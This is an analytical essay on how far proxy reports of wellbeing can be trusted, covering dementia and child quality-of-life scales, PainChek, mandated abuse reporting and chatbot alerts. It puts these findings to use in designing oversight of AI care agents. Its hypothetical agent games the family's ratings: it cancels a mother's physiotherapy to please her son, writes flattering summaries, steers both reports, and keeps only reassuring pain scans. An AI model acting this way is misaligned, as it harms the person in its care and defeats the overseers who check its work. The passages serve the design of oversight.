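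PedsQL is a quality-of-life questionnaire for children. Varni, Limbers and Burwinkle (2007) recommend it from the age of five in *How young can children reliably and validly self-report*, though most such questionnaires start at eight. The 23 items in PedsQL cover physical, emotional, social and school life, and the child says how much of a problem each has been in the past month. Children aged 5 to 7 choose between three faces, from happy to sad. Parents fill in a matching form, which is the only one for children aged 2 to 4.

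The woman with advanced dementia is past the stage DEMQOL was designed for, and a four-year-old is too young to answer PedsQL. A verifier would have to rely mostly on proxies for both, so it matters how proxies' reports go wrong.

### Correlation, agreement and bias

Bias is an error in the same direction each time, whereas random disagreement can go in either direction. In the invented scores below for five people, one group of proxies always rates 10 points too low, and the other errs in both directions but is right on average.

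| Person | Own rating | Biased proxy | Scattered proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 30 | 55 |
| B | 50 | 40 | 35 |
| C | 60 | 50 | 60 |
| D | 70 | 60 | 85 |
| E | 80 | 70 | 65 |
| Average | 60 | 50 | 60 |
| Correlation with own rating | | 1.00 | 0.61 |
| Intraclass correlation | | 0.83 | 0.66 |

Subtracting 10 from every rating doesn't change the correlation, so the biased proxies' ratings correlate perfectly with those of the people they speak for, even though the proxies never give the right score. The intraclass correlation (ICC), in the form used here, measures how closely the two scores agree, so both kinds of error lower it. A verifier who knew about the bias could add 10 to each rating and recover every score. No such correction would work for the scattered proxies, though their average for a whole care home would be right.

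Both patterns occur in real families. In *An observational study of patient versus parental perceptions*, which examined children with chronic pain, parents' and children's average total scores did not differ significantly. But the differences within families ranged from about −41 to +41 points out of 100, and only 30% of pairs came within 4.5 points, the smallest difference that matters clinically. *Exploring Health‐Related Quality of Life in Children With Pulmonary Hypertension* found the opposite pattern in children with high blood pressure in the lungs. Their scores and their parents' scores had a correlation of 0.77 for physical functioning, yet the children rated themselves significantly better than their parents rated them.

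### Carers rate lower than people with dementia

*Understanding the influence of different proxy perspectives* (Engel, Sokolova and colleagues, 2024) combined 96 studies in which people with dementia and their proxies filled in the same questionnaire. Proxies gave lower ratings on almost all the questionnaires. On the QOL-AD, which runs from 13 to 52, people with dementia averaged 34.7 and proxies who gave their own opinion averaged 30.4. The pooled intraclass correlation (ICC), a measure of agreement between the two sets of ratings, was only 0.30, though it comes from just six studies. The gap also grew with severity, from 0.39 standard deviations in mild dementia to 0.74 in moderate and 1.28 in severe dementia, though the figure for severe dementia is based on only four results.

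On DEMQOL too, proxies probably rated quality of life lower than people with dementia did, if the studies reported raw totals. The proxies' average total was higher, at 94.3 compared with 92.2, but their form has three more questions, each worth up to four points. Dividing by the number of questions gives 3.04 for proxies and 3.29 for people with dementia.

This weakens the review's main finding, that the gap is smaller when proxies answer as they think the person would (0.25 standard deviations) than when they give their own view (0.53). Of the 62 results behind the smaller figure, 18 came from DEMQOL. A 2012 study by Bosboom and others, which Engel and colleagues include, is better evidence because it used both instructions with the same questionnaire, QOL-AD. People with dementia averaged 34.7, carers guessing their answers 32.1, and carers giving their own view 29.5. Changing the instruction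 halved the gap, from 5.2 points to 2.6.

Part of the remaining difference may come from different standards of comparison. Engel and colleagues cite interviews in which people with dementia compared themselves with their peers, while carers compared them with who they used to be. A son who remembers his mother running a business may rate her life low, while she may rate it high because she is doing better than the woman in the next room, and both ratings could be accurate.

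### Parents can err in either direction

Parents of ill children tend to rate their child's quality of life lower than the child does. *Is there a difference between child self-ratings and parent proxy-ratings*, a systematic review on attention-deficit hyperactivity disorder, found that children gave significantly higher total scores than their parents in 8 of 12 studies, with no significant difference in the other four. Parents of children in ordinary schools can give the higher ratings, as they did in *Factors influencing agreement between child self-report and parent proxy-reports*, which covered 103 children aged about 5 to 8 and found poor agreement (ICC 0.09). *Health-Related Quality of Life in Kindergarten Children with Developmental Language Disorder* found that mothers rated their children's quality of life about 13 points higher than the children did. Because the direction of the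 difference varies even among children with a diagnosis, a verifier can't apply one correction to all parents' ratings.

Who asks the questions can affect the answers. Hartman, Emons and Oort (2026), in *Parental presence is associated with parent–child agreement in quality of life assessment*, studied 303 Dutch children aged 5 to 7. A trained student interviewed 106 of them at school. The other 197 answered at home, where a parent read out the questions and wrote down the answers. The home group's scores correlated with their mothers' ratings at 0.40 to 0.54, while the school group's correlations were near zero. Children at home also gave scores 0.7 to 1 standard deviation higher in every area except emotions, though parents' ratings hardly differed between the groups.

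Hartman and colleagues think parents probably helped by explaining words and jogging memories. In their abstract, they attribute the better agreement to the children's higher scores, but that can explain only the smaller gap. As the table above shows, raising every score by the same amount doesn't change the correlation, so parents must also have affected which children scored high and which scored low. They may have made the questions clearer. But the parents were supposed to fill in their own forms just before writing down their children's answers, and some may have steered the child toward what they had just written. We can't separate help from influence in this study, and Hartman and colleagues warn that higher agreement doesn't by itself show that the answers are more valid.

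Varni and colleagues analysed forms from 8,591 children and found that even at five, chronically ill children scored lower than healthy ones (74.8 against 83.2), as expected if children that young can report their own quality of life. But about 70% of the sample answered by post, and the researchers told parents of the youngest to help. Varni also holds the copyright to the questionnaire, PedsQL, and receives payments connected with it. The Dutch children, who answered without a parent present, were not very consistent across related questions. One five-year-old said she had trouble walking but none running. She explained that she had tripped in the schoolyard that day, so her answer was true but gave the researchers little information about her month.

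### Why proxies see mobility better than mood

Parents' ratings agree more closely with their children's on physical functioning, which parents can observe, than on emotions, which they have to infer. Varni and colleagues cite a 2001 review by Eiser and Morse, in which correlations between parents and children were generally above 0.5 for physical functioning and below 0.3 for emotional and social life. In childhood cancer, *Disagreement between mothers' and fathers' rating of health-related quality of life* found an intraclass correlation (ICC) between mothers and children of 0.65 on emotions at diagnosis, but only 0.13 once treatment was under way. The ICC for physical functioning fell only from 0.78 to 0.68. The samples were small, with 35 pairs at diagnosis and 23 later.

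Varni's own data seem to contradict the rule, since the ICC for five-year-olds was 0.62 on emotions and 0.36 on physical health, perhaps because most healthy five-year-olds run about without difficulty. Their physical scores bunch near the top, so small errors are enough to change the children's ranking. Among chronically ill children, whose physical health varies more, agreement was better on physical health than on emotions at every age from seven up.

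How the proxy feels can also affect the rating. An exhausted son may remember his mother's worst days and assume that she feels as he does. Engel and colleagues cite earlier studies that link the gap between proxy and self-ratings to carers' mood and sense of burden, but they had too little data to test this themselves. *HRQoL in Barth Syndrome*, a small study of a rare genetic disease, found that parents with a worse quality of life also rated their children's lower. But these parents may have been unhappy because their children were doing badly, so the finding doesn't show that unhappiness distorted the ratings. A better test would be whether unhappy parents' ratings fall further below their children's own ratings than contented parents' ratings do.

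### Whom to believe

Researchers who distrust self-report point to impaired insight, meaning that the illness has damaged a person's awareness of their own condition. A man may say he washes himself and cooks when he has done neither for a year. Kinchin (2025) acknowledges in *Self-reported quality of life in progressive cognitive decline* that answers in moderate to severe dementia also change a good deal when interviewers repeat the questions.

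*Validity and Sensitivity to Change of a Self‐Report Quality of Life Measure* covers 58 patients with Korsakoff's syndrome, a severe memory disorder, over about five months. Their caregivers reported significant improvement on five subscales, including autonomy and feeling at home, while the patients' own scores did not change significantly. It is hard to tell whose reports were more accurate. The patients may have failed to notice that their lives had improved, or the caregivers may have wanted to see improvement, especially if they had provided the care.

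Kinchin argues against abandoning self-report once someone is diagnosed with dementia. People can often answer for years after the diagnosis, particularly in shorter sessions at a good time of day. Relying on proxies instead may also understate patients' quality of life, a concern that NICE, England's medicines assessor, raised when it considered the Alzheimer's drug lecanemab in 2024. A more serious objection is that routinely discounting what patients say repeats the disbelief that hid the abuse at Winterbourne View.

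Impaired insight is a much better reason to doubt reports of contentment than reports of distress. A woman who doesn't remember that her carer failed to come will say that everything is fine, so a verifier can learn little about neglect from her good rating. If she says that a carer hurts her, her poor insight into her own memory is a weak reason to dismiss the claim. She may still be mistaken, since dementia can cause false accusations, but a verifier can visit to check without first deciding whether she is a reliable witness in general.

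### When the two reports drift apart

Many researchers recommend collecting both proxy reports and self-reports. *Health-Related Quality of Life in Children with Acute Leukaemia*, a review that also covers brain tumours, suggests that disagreement between parent and child may signal unmet needs. A verifier could record the gap between the two reports every few months and investigate when it widens.

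An alarm based on a widening gap would often go off under a loyal agent, because the gap grows as dementia gets worse. The gap is also noisier than either rating alone. If each rating has a random error with a standard deviation of 5 points, a change in one person's rating has an error of 5 × √2, or about 7, and a change in the gap has an error of 5 × √4, or 10. The gap would have to move by about 20 points before a verifier could be fairly confident that the change wasn't chance, compared with about 14 for the mother's rating alone.

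More seriously, betrayal may not widen the gap between the mother's and son's ratings. If the agent asks the mother the questions and also writes the son's Sunday summary, it can influence both reports, much as a Dutch parent could influence both forms. The two might then agree unusually well, so a verifier should also worry if the gap suddenly closes. Someone other than the agent or the son should ask her the questions before the son gives his rating.

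The direction of the gap between a relative's rating and the person's own is probably more useful than its size. Relatives of people with dementia usually give the lower rating, so it is unusual for a son to rate his mother's life much higher than she does. Suppose this happens in 10% of families with a loyal agent and 40% of families whose agent sends misleading summaries (both figures are invented). Seeing it would then raise a 5% suspicion that the agent is misleading the family to about 17%, because the likelihood ratio is 4.

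Kinchin suggests teaching carers to read the person while she can still answer for herself. The verifier could also use this period to measure each carer's bias. If the mother's ratings average 5 points above her son's, the verifier could later add 5 to his. This correction would become less accurate as the usual gap grows, but it would be better than none. It wouldn't work for people not yet born, since nobody can compare a proxy's guess about them with their own answer.

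### An agent trained to please the son

Suppose the provider asks the son to rate the agent out of five stars after each Sunday summary, and trains the agent on the ratings. He will give high ratings when he visits and finds his mother well, so the training partly serves her. But he will also give them for lower bills, fewer calls at work and a reassuring tone. Comforting her at three in the morning won't raise the agent's rating if he never hears about it.

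Unlike the models that learned to manipulate susceptible users, such an agent could betray the mother without deceiving anyone. If her son, who gives the ratings, would rather save the physiotherapy money, the agent learns to cancel her physiotherapy because that pleases him.

Varni and colleagues estimate that parents' reports typically explain only 10% to 25% of the variation in children's own reports. If the son's ratings match his mother's view about as closely, at least three-quarters of the variation in his ratings comes from something else. Much of that may be chance, but training would reward the agent for raising the ratings through whatever part it can influence.

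Training can also make a correction for bias wrong. The son might at first rate his mother's quality of life 10 points lower than she does, like the biased proxies in the table. After a year of well-written summaries, he might rate it 10 points higher than she does. A verifier who still adds 10 points to his ratings will then overestimate her own rating by 20 points.

A provider with thousands of clients could measure this inflation by sending a randomly chosen half of the families a plain list of visits, medicines and payments instead of the agent's summary for two months. If those families' ratings fall while their relatives' condition stays the same as in the other half, the summaries had been raising the ratings without improving care. The provider could also ask family members how the client would rate the week, since that wording halved the gap in Bosboom's study. This would help with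 an honest relative who hadn't considered the client's view, but not with one who is protecting an inheritance.

### Reading pain from a face

Dementia can make pain hard to report, and people may show it through agitation or aggression instead. *Towards person-centered pain management in dementia* cites Australian data in which 65.6% of people referred for such behaviour were in pain. Staff who misread the behaviour may give antipsychotic drugs instead of treating the pain. Software that recognises pain might reduce the need for proxies without removing it.

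Care homes already use one such tool, an app called PainChek. *Pain in people with dementia is a significant contributor* drew on 2.1 million PainChek assessments of 89,230 nursing-home residents. A member of staff points a phone or tablet at the resident for three seconds, and the software checks for nine facial signs of pain, such as tightened eyelids. The staff member then completes a checklist of 33 other signs in the resident's voice, movement, behaviour, activity and body. Each sign present adds a point, and the app rates a total of 0 to 6 as no pain, 7 to 11 as mild, 12 to 15 as moderate and 16 or more as severe.

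PainChek is therefore mostly a proxy report with an automated part. If the software found all nine facial signs and the staff member ticked nothing, the score would be 9, which counts as mild pain. Six facial signs alone would count as no pain. A home that wanted low pain scores could get them by having staff tick fewer items, without tampering with the software.

Sampson, Davies and Vickerstaff (2025), in *Evaluation of the psychometric properties of PainChek in older general hospital patients*, tested the PainChek app on 63 people with dementia in two London hospitals. They compared it with PAINAD, a scale on which an observer scores signs such as breathing and facial expression. The correlation between the two scores was 0.53 at rest and 0.79 after the patient had moved, and they conclude that PainChek is valid and reliable. But the same researcher filled in PAINAD and one of the two PainChek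 assessments, so one score could have influenced the other.

The two tools also produced different estimates of how many people were in pain. At rest, PAINAD indicated pain in 40% of patients, whereas 86% of PainChek assessments indicated none. Two researchers using PainChek at the same time put a resting patient in the same category 78% of the time, but much of that agreement could be due to chance because both chose "no pain" so often. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.15. Kappa can be misleadingly low when nearly everyone falls into one category, and an alternative statistic gave 0.76, so PainChek's reliability at rest is still uncertain.

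A study of 103 residents in American nursing homes had a better design, because two raters worked separately, each with a different tool. In *The PainChek® Pain Assessment Tool*, Mak, Burack and colleagues (2025) report that PainChek agreed with the Abbey Pain Scale, another checklist for observers, 93% of the time for no pain and 69% of the time for mild pain. Two of the five authors work for PainChek.

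Neither comparison used the patients' own reports. In the London study, 24 people had mild or very mild dementia, and many of them could probably have said whether they were in pain. Their answers would have been a better check on the software than another observer's opinion.

Sampson's sample is also too small to show whether the app works equally well for everyone. It included 14 Black patients and 2 Asian patients. If 40% of the Black patients were in pain, an estimate of how often the app missed it would be based on about six people. A verifier would need far larger samples, with separate error rates for different skin colours and for conditions that change the face, such as stroke or Parkinson's disease.

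The timing of a scan also affects the result. PainChek found some pain in 14% of assessments at rest and 33% after movement. Scans taken while the woman with dementia sits in her chair could look reassuring even as standing becomes more painful for her. A verifier should fix the scan times in advance and include moments when someone helps her up. Otherwise, an agent with a camera in her home could scan her every hour and keep only the readings from when she was asleep.

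## Mandated reporters and other bystanders: what happened when schools closed

Pain scores and a son's rating of his mother's life exist only because someone asked for them, but bystanders can notice harm without being asked. A teacher may see a six-year-old flinch, or wear the same dirty shirt all week. She is neither the beneficiary nor the appointing party, and she usually gains nothing by speaking up, so her word may be better evidence than a parent's. But she has reasons to keep quiet, since she may be wrong and the family will be angry. American law therefore makes it a crime for her not to report suspected abuse or neglect.

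### Who must report, and what follows

In 1962 the pediatrician C. Henry Kempe warned that physical abuse was killing and disabling American children and often went unreported. Within four years every state had passed some kind of reporting law, according to an investigation by NBC News and ProPublica. Federal law now requires states to have such laws, and Child Welfare Information Gateway's *Mandatory Reporting of Child Abuse and Neglect* (2023) lists who must report in each state. Teachers, doctors, childcare workers, social workers and police officers are usually included, and eighteen states require every adult to report.

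Mandated reporters must report when they have a suspicion, even without proof. Pennsylvania sets the threshold at "reasonable suspicion". The pediatrician Benjamin Levi told ProPublica that this is a feeling, and that training courses don't define it.

A report normally goes to a hotline, where staff screen out some calls and pass on the rest. A caseworker may then visit the home, question the parents and child, and decide whether the evidence substantiates the allegation. In fiscal 2024, agencies received 4.365 million referrals and screened in 47.1% of them, according to Child Welfare Monitor's *Child Maltreatment 2024* (2026). Agencies identified 532,228 children as victims.

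### Florida in spring 2020

School staff make more reports of suspected child abuse and neglect than any other group, over 20% of the national total in 2018. When schools closed in March 2020, staff stopped seeing millions of children in person almost overnight.

Baron, Goldstein and Wallace (2020), in *Suffering in silence*, used Florida's hotline records to estimate the effect of the closures. All of the state's schools closed at once, so the researchers could not compare closed schools with open ones. Instead, they fitted a model to monthly figures going back to 2004, allowing for the season, the year and the long-term trend, and used it to predict March and April 2020. The model's predictions had been close to the actual figures in every month from August to February. The hotline then received about 4,200 fewer allegations than predicted in March and 10,700 fewer in April, a shortfall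 of about 27%. The researchers also ran their county-level test on 192 earlier months, treating each as if schools had closed, and almost none showed so large a drop.

School closures probably explain much of the shortfall. Allegations fell by 6,033 between March and April, about as much as they had fallen in recent years when the summer holidays began (an average of 5,956 between May and June). They also fell more steeply in counties with more school nurses and psychologists per pupil. This finding is weaker, because the researchers tested ten school district characteristics and found no such pattern for guidance counsellors or social workers. Allegations rose by about 12% in May while schools were still shut, so the closures were not the only factor. Children were also seeing less of doctors and relatives.

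Baron and colleagues extrapolate to 212,500 missing allegations nationwide. Caseworkers normally substantiate 20–22% of allegations from school staff, so the researchers estimate that agencies failed to confirm roughly 40,000 cases. This assumes that the missing allegations were as likely to be substantiated as the average allegation from school staff. If the closures mostly stopped teachers from reporting doubtful cases, the number would be much smaller.

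### Less abuse or less detection?

Leaving mistaken reports aside,

reports = cases of maltreatment × share of cases that someone reports.

A 27% fall in reports could mean that maltreatment stayed the same and bystanders reported 27% less of it. It could also mean that maltreatment rose by 20% and the share reported fell by 39%, or that maltreatment fell by 27%. Researchers can't tell which happened from hotline figures alone, so they need evidence that doesn't depend on teachers' reports.

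Sege and Stephens (2021), in *Child Physical Abuse Did Not Increase During the Pandemic*, cited a decline in emergency visits for abuse and stable hospital admissions. They suggested that strong families, community resources and government aid had prevented many cases. Arons (2022), in *An Unintended Abolition*, made a similar argument about New York City, where child deaths fell during the shutdown and reports did not surge in the autumn. Arons wants to abolish the present child protection system, but the lack of a surge is some evidence against a hidden backlog of cases. It isn't decisive, because detection can recover slowly. In Chile, reports stayed below their earlier level for nearly two years after schools began to reopen, according to Rutgers' *COVID-19 School Closures Curbed Reporting of Child Violence Incidents in Chile*.

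Severe injuries are probably the better evidence, because it is much harder for a parent to keep an unconscious child away from hospital than a bruised one. A study of several American emergency departments found that visits related to physical abuse fell by 19%, and that the entire drop was in less severe cases, according to Medical Xpress' *Child abuse evaluations in emergency departments drop during pandemic, but reason unclear* (2022). This suggests that serious physical abuse neither rose nor fell much in that period. It may have risen later. *Abusive Head Trauma in Infants During the COVID-19 Pandemic* found that such injuries were stable in the Paris area in 2020 and nearly doubled in 2021, though the study covered only 99 infants.

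Hospitals see little emotional neglect. Vermeulen, Alink and van Berkel (2022), in *Child Maltreatment During School and Childcare Closure Due to the COVID-19 Pandemic*, asked 444 Dutch teachers and childcare workers about the children they knew. From the answers, the researchers estimated that emotional neglect, including witnessing domestic violence, was three times as common during the first lockdown as in normal times. They found no significant change in other kinds of maltreatment. Findings seem to depend a good deal on the type of data used. One systematic review found 13 studies in which maltreatment rose and 8 in which it fell, and *Child maltreatment during the COVID-19 pandemic* notes that many of the studies reporting a fall relied on records from child-protection agencies and police.

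The following school year allowed a better comparison, because some American schools had reopened and others hadn't. In *The Unintended Cost of Distance Learning*, Kim (2025) compared counties that taught remotely for at least half the year's weeks with those that did so for fewer. In the more remote counties, the number of school-age children reported fell by an additional 7.2%, mainly because teachers reported fewer, while deaths that Kim links to maltreatment rose by 13.4%. Neither change appeared among children under five, who were too young for school.

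The number of substantiated cases did not differ significantly between the two groups. Caseworkers may have dismissed most of the lost reports anyway. Or detection may have worsened by about 7% while maltreatment rose by about 8%, leaving the number of substantiated cases unchanged. The rise in deaths supports the second explanation, but Kim infers maltreatment from death-certificate codes for homicides and accidents, which can misclassify deaths. More American teenagers were shot in those years, and if shootings rose most in cities that kept their schools closed, some of those deaths could be mistaken for maltreatment. The evidence that detection worsened is strong, but the evidence that more children died as a result is only suggestive.

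### Pennsylvania after Sandusky

When schools closed, children lost contact with many of the adults required to report abuse. A few years earlier, Pennsylvania had increased the number of people with that duty. Jerry Sandusky, an assistant football coach at Penn State University, had abused boys for about 15 years. Another coach saw him with a boy in the shower and told his superiors, who did not stop Sandusky. The coach had done all that state law required, because staff who suspected abuse had only to tell a supervisor, as Center for Health Journalism's *As states embrace mandatory reporting to curb child abuse, dissenters voice doubts* (2017) explains. Reforms signed in 2014 made staff report directly to the state hotline. The state also extended the duty to almost everyone who works or volunteers with children, broadened the definition of abuse, and raised the maximum penalty for failing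 to report to ten years in prison.

Pennsylvania received 24,615 reports of suspected abuse in 2010 and substantiated one in seven, according to News-Aegis' *Questions remain about effectiveness of legal reforms following Sandusky sexual abuse scandal*. In 2015 it received 40,590 and substantiated one in ten, but spending on investigations had risen by only 6%. In early 2015, officials estimated that 4 in 10 callers to the hotline gave up while on hold.

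ProPublica and NBC News compared the five years after the reforms with the five before. The number of children reported as possible victims of abuse or serious neglect rose by 72%, to nearly 200,000, and caseworkers substantiated about 6,000 more cases. That is roughly one for every 14 additional children investigated. The results for sexual abuse, the reason for the reforms, were worse:

| Period | Children investigated for sexual abuse | Substantiated | Share |
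|---|---|---|---|
| 2010–2014 | 29,766 | 10,410 | 35.0% |
| 2015–2019 | 42,366 | 10,399 | 24.5% |

Todd Stephens, a state representative who helped lead the reforms, thinks the 6,000 children might not otherwise have got help. He may be right about many of them, but the state had also widened its definition of abuse, so some would not have counted as victims before. Critics point out that abuse killed or nearly killed 194 children in 2021, up from 96 in 2014, but that isn't good evidence against the reforms either. State officials think better record-keeping contributed to the rise, and WHYY's *Study finds spike in Pennsylvania child abuse-related deaths* attributes the early part of it to the new definition and increased reporting.

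The number of reports has not fallen much. The Pennsylvania Department of Human Services counted 39,486 reports in 2025 and substantiated 11.6% of them. But investigations have become faster, with 72 taking more than 60 days, down from 661 in 2023.

### Why a wider duty can weaken each report

A teacher who must report only strong suspicions passes on the clearest cases. If the law lowers the threshold, the cases she adds are by definition ones she was less sure about. Suppose that 2,000 of 100,000 children are being abused, and that caseworkers recognise abuse whenever they investigate it but have time for only 2,000 investigations. (These figures are invented.)

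| | Narrow duty | Wide duty |
|---|---|---|
| Abused children reported | 800 (40%) | 1,000 (50%) |
| Other children reported | 980 (1%) | 3,920 (4%) |
| Likelihood ratio of a report | 40 | 12.5 |
| Chance that a reported child is abused | 45% | 20% |
| Abused children found | 800 | 407 |

Under the wide duty, bystanders report 200 more abused children, but caseworkers find about half as many as under the narrower duty, because they can't investigate everyone and have to choose at random. Better screening would help, and with enough caseworkers the wide duty would find all 1,000. Pennsylvania widened the duty without first paying for either. A lower threshold does have one advantage. The absence of a report becomes slightly stronger evidence that a child isn't being abused, with the likelihood ratio falling from 0.61 to 0.52.

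Penalties can make this worse. A teacher can be prosecuted for wrongly staying silent but risks very little by wrongly reporting. Haven Evans, who worked at the Pennsylvania hotline in 2015, said that many callers admitted they were reporting because of the new penalties. A report from someone who would have called whatever she saw has a likelihood ratio of 1, so it is not evidence of abuse. Caseworkers dismissed the allegations for 24 of every 25 children whom Pennsylvania's educators referred to them between 2015 and 2019.

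### Families investigated without cause

Even a report that is later dismissed brings a stranger to the door to question the children and search the cupboards. April Lee, a mother in Philadelphia, estimates people have reported her about 20 times in two decades. In 2013, after someone drugged and raped her, she told a doctor she was struggling. She believes the clinic then called the hotline. The city found that she wasn't caring for her three children adequately and took them. She then became addicted and homeless, and it took her five years to get them back.

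Lisa Mothee's newborn tested positive for opioids in 2017. She told the court that she had taken a Percocet for pain late in pregnancy. The city's lawyer said the city had no reason to believe her children were in danger, but the judge had all five removed. Another judge returned them eight months later.

These are cases that journalists chose, so they don't show how often investigations do serious harm. But the burden clearly falls unevenly. In Philadelphia, about 42% of children were Black, compared with 66% of those reported. New York's shutdown offers a rough test of how many removals are necessary. The number of children removed from their homes fell by over half, according to *Reducing Family Separations in New York City*, and Arons found no sign of more abuse. Families were also getting extra government money at the time, which may have protected some children.

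The duty to report suspected abuse can also keep doctors and others from seeing children at all, because some parents stay away for fear of being reported. The sociologist Kelley Fong interviewed poor mothers in Rhode Island and Connecticut, and some said they avoided public assistance because they feared a call to child protection. A hospital reported David Oh, a Philadelphia councilman, after his son broke a collarbone at martial arts. Oh said that parents in poor neighbourhoods now hesitate to take a child to hospital after a fall from a bike.

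Jon Rubin, the state official who oversees the hotline, asked how many children's lives critics would risk to reduce over-reporting. But anyone could still call if the duty to report were abolished. A more modest option is Philadelphia's plan for a second hotline, for professionals who think a family needs help but don't suspect danger.

### Volunteer visitors and cameras

Some observers have no duty to report. In the United States, staff and volunteers from long-term care ombudsman programmes visit nursing homes and take up residents' complaints. Federal rules exempt them from state reporting duties and generally require the resident's consent before they share what she tells them, so she can talk to them without starting an investigation she doesn't want. If she can't consent, her representative can, but the ombudsman may act without the representative's consent if the representative seems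 to be acting against her.

A volunteer has less training than an inspector but can visit far more often, which gives her some of the advantage the undercover reporter had at Winterbourne View. Still, a visitor who misses something once will probably miss it again. Visitors are also easy to exclude. In March 2020 federal officials told nursing homes to keep out almost all visitors, including volunteers, so residents lost their bystanders in the same month that schoolchildren lost theirs.

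A camera in a nursing-home resident's room can record all the time. Texas passed the first state law giving residents a right to one in 2001, and other states have followed. In the mid-2000s, investigators for New York's attorney general hid a camera in a man's room in a Rochester nursing home, with his family's permission. The footage showed that staff were not giving him care they had recorded in his chart. This is strong evidence of neglect that a chart review would not have produced. But families and investigators mostly install cameras where they already suspect something, so we can't judge from these successes how much cameras miss. A camera won't show that a pill is the wrong one, and a carer can step out of its view.

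A camera that can catch rough handling also invades the resident's privacy by filming her while someone washes her or changes her pad. If she has advanced dementia, she can't agree to this, and her son may be the one watching. The camera also films her roommate, which is why Texas requires the roommate's consent. Keeping the recordings sealed until a specific concern arises would protect the resident's privacy better than a live feed to her son's phone. With a live feed, he might also decide he needn't visit, and then he would miss things in the room that the camera doesn't show.

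### Chatbots that raise the alarm

AI systems have begun to act as reporters. In September 2025 OpenAI introduced parental controls for ChatGPT, which a parent and teenager set up by linking their accounts. If the software detects signs that the teenager may be thinking of self-harm, a small team of people reviews the conversation, and if they see acute distress they alert the parent by email, text message or phone notification. OpenAI's reviewers may contact the police about threats to other people.

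OpenAI conceded at the launch that there would be false alarms but gave no rate. Gaggle, software that scans what pupils write on school accounts, gives some idea of the problem. The Associated Press reported in August 2025 that it had raised about 1,200 alerts in ten months in Lawrence, Kansas, and that school officials judged almost two-thirds to be non-issues.

Even a good detector will produce many false alarms when real danger is rare. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Suppose the same is true of a million teenagers, and that software catches 90% of those at risk but wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It would flag 1,350 teenagers correctly and 9,985 wrongly, so about 12% of its alerts would be right, close to the share for Pennsylvania's reports. Human reviewers can raise that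 share, but a teenager who learns that ChatGPT may tell her parents might stop confiding in it, as the mothers in Fong's research avoided the welfare office.

Missed cases create pressure to report more. In June 2025 OpenAI banned a Canadian user after its systems flagged the user's conversations about violence, but it decided the conversations did not meet its threshold for telling the police. The user carried out a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026. OpenAI then loosened its criteria for telling the police, much as Pennsylvania had loosened its reporting criteria after the Sandusky case. A company can make this change for every user at once, so police forces and hotlines would have even less time to prepare than Pennsylvania's counties did.

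Who receives the alert also matters. Teachers report to the state partly because the parent may be the abuser. An alert that goes only to the parent is useful for a suicidal teenager with a loving family, but could be dangerous for one whose father is hurting her. Such an alert would also do little for a four-year-old or a woman with advanced dementia, who won't type out what is wrong.

### When an agent replaces the witness

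A child whose school taught remotely in 2020–21 still had a teacher and may have learned a fair amount. But the teacher could no longer see whether the child was limping or ask him to stay behind after class, and reports of suspected abuse and neglect fell. An AI tutor could have the same effect while teaching much better. Its provider would measure test scores, but nobody would record that one fewer adult saw the child every day.

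Suppose four people see a child regularly, and each has an independent 20% chance of noticing and reporting abuse. At least one of them will report it 59% of the time. With two people the figure is 36%, and with one it is 20%. An agent could make up for the missing people by watching for signs of abuse itself, and might be better at it than a tired teacher. But it would be unreliable at noticing and reporting its own neglect, and copies of the same model would tend to overlook the same signs.

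This makes the cancelled physiotherapy more serious for the woman with dementia. The physiotherapist saw her stand up every week and might have asked why she had become weaker. By cancelling the sessions, the agent also removed the person most likely to notice the effect, perhaps without intending to. An agent that looks for savings will tend to cut human visits because they are expensive, and each cut makes the next one harder to detect.

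A verifier could therefore use the clinic's and carers' own records to count how many people who don't work for the provider see her in person each month. Any large drop should prompt a visit, whatever reason the agent gives. The provider could also be required to tell an outside body before its agent stops the last regular visits by someone independent, because after that there may be nobody left to report anything.

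## Children's commissioners and the regulation of AI companions

An outside body needs both powers and staff to act on such a warning. Many countries already have an official who might do this for children, called a children's ombudsman or children's commissioner. Norway created the first in 1981, Ireland legislated for one in 2002, and England did so in 2004. Ombudsmen typically investigate complaints, while commissioners advise governments and campaign, but an office's title doesn't reliably indicate what it can do.

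AI companions are chatbots marketed as friends, confidants or romantic partners. They pose a problem for children's commissioners because a twelve-year-old can download one himself, so there may be no appointing party.

### Powers over public bodies and over companies

The table compares the three children's offices with two regulators that have questioned AI companies, Australia's eSafety Commissioner and the FTC.

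| Office | Individual complaints | Own inquiries | Whom it can compel to give information | Binding orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norway's Ombudsman for Children | Advises but can't decide them | Yes | Public bodies and children's institutions | No |
| Ireland's Ombudsman for Children | Yes, about public services | Yes | Mainly public services | No |
| England's Children's Commissioner | Generally no, but helps children in care | Yes | Bodies with public functions | No |
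| eSafety | Yes, about some kinds of online abuse | Yes | Online services | Yes |
| FTC | Records them but doesn't resolve them | Yes | Companies | Yes, after legal proceedings |

Norway's ombudsman can also enter any institution for children. England's commissioner can enter premises other than private homes to talk to children or see how staff care for them. These powers are useful in a children's home, but an AI companion runs in a data centre and on the child's phone, so entering a building would not help a commissioner inspect it.

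The power to demand records is more promising. In 2022 England's commissioner, Rachel de Souza, used it to get figures on strip searches from London's Metropolitan Police. Officers had strip-searched 650 children between 2018 and 2020, and in 23% of cases there was no confirmation that an appropriate adult had been present. The police already held these records, and the commissioner could obtain them without a complaint from a child.

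But her power covers only bodies with public functions. If a state school used an AI tutor, she could ask the school what it knew about the tutor, but she could not make the company that built it hand over its test results.

### Who complains to an office built for children

The Irish office received 1,812 complaints in 2022 and 1,790 in 2023. Children can complain to it directly, and it works hard to tell them so, but parents make most of the complaints and children typically make only a few per cent. If the share was 3% in 2022, about 54 children complained that year, or roughly one in 22,000 of the 1.2 million children in Ireland.

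A complaints channel built for children mostly receives reports that other people make on their behalf. This doesn't mean the office has failed, since a four-year-old needs someone to complain for her and an older child may have asked a parent to do it. But the channel relies largely on parents being observant and persistent, so it works worst for a child whose parent is absent or is the cause of the complaint.

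Children don't reliably tell a chatbot when it upsets them, even though doing so takes no effort, and those who don't are unlikely to write to an ombudsman. Australia's regulator, eSafety, surveyed 1,950 children aged 10 to 17 for *Findings from transparency notices on AI companion apps*. Of those who had used an AI assistant or companion, 47% said that it had at some point made them feel upset, worried, unsafe or otherwise bad. Only 45% of those who had felt bad had ever told the chatbot, and most of them had done so only some of the time.

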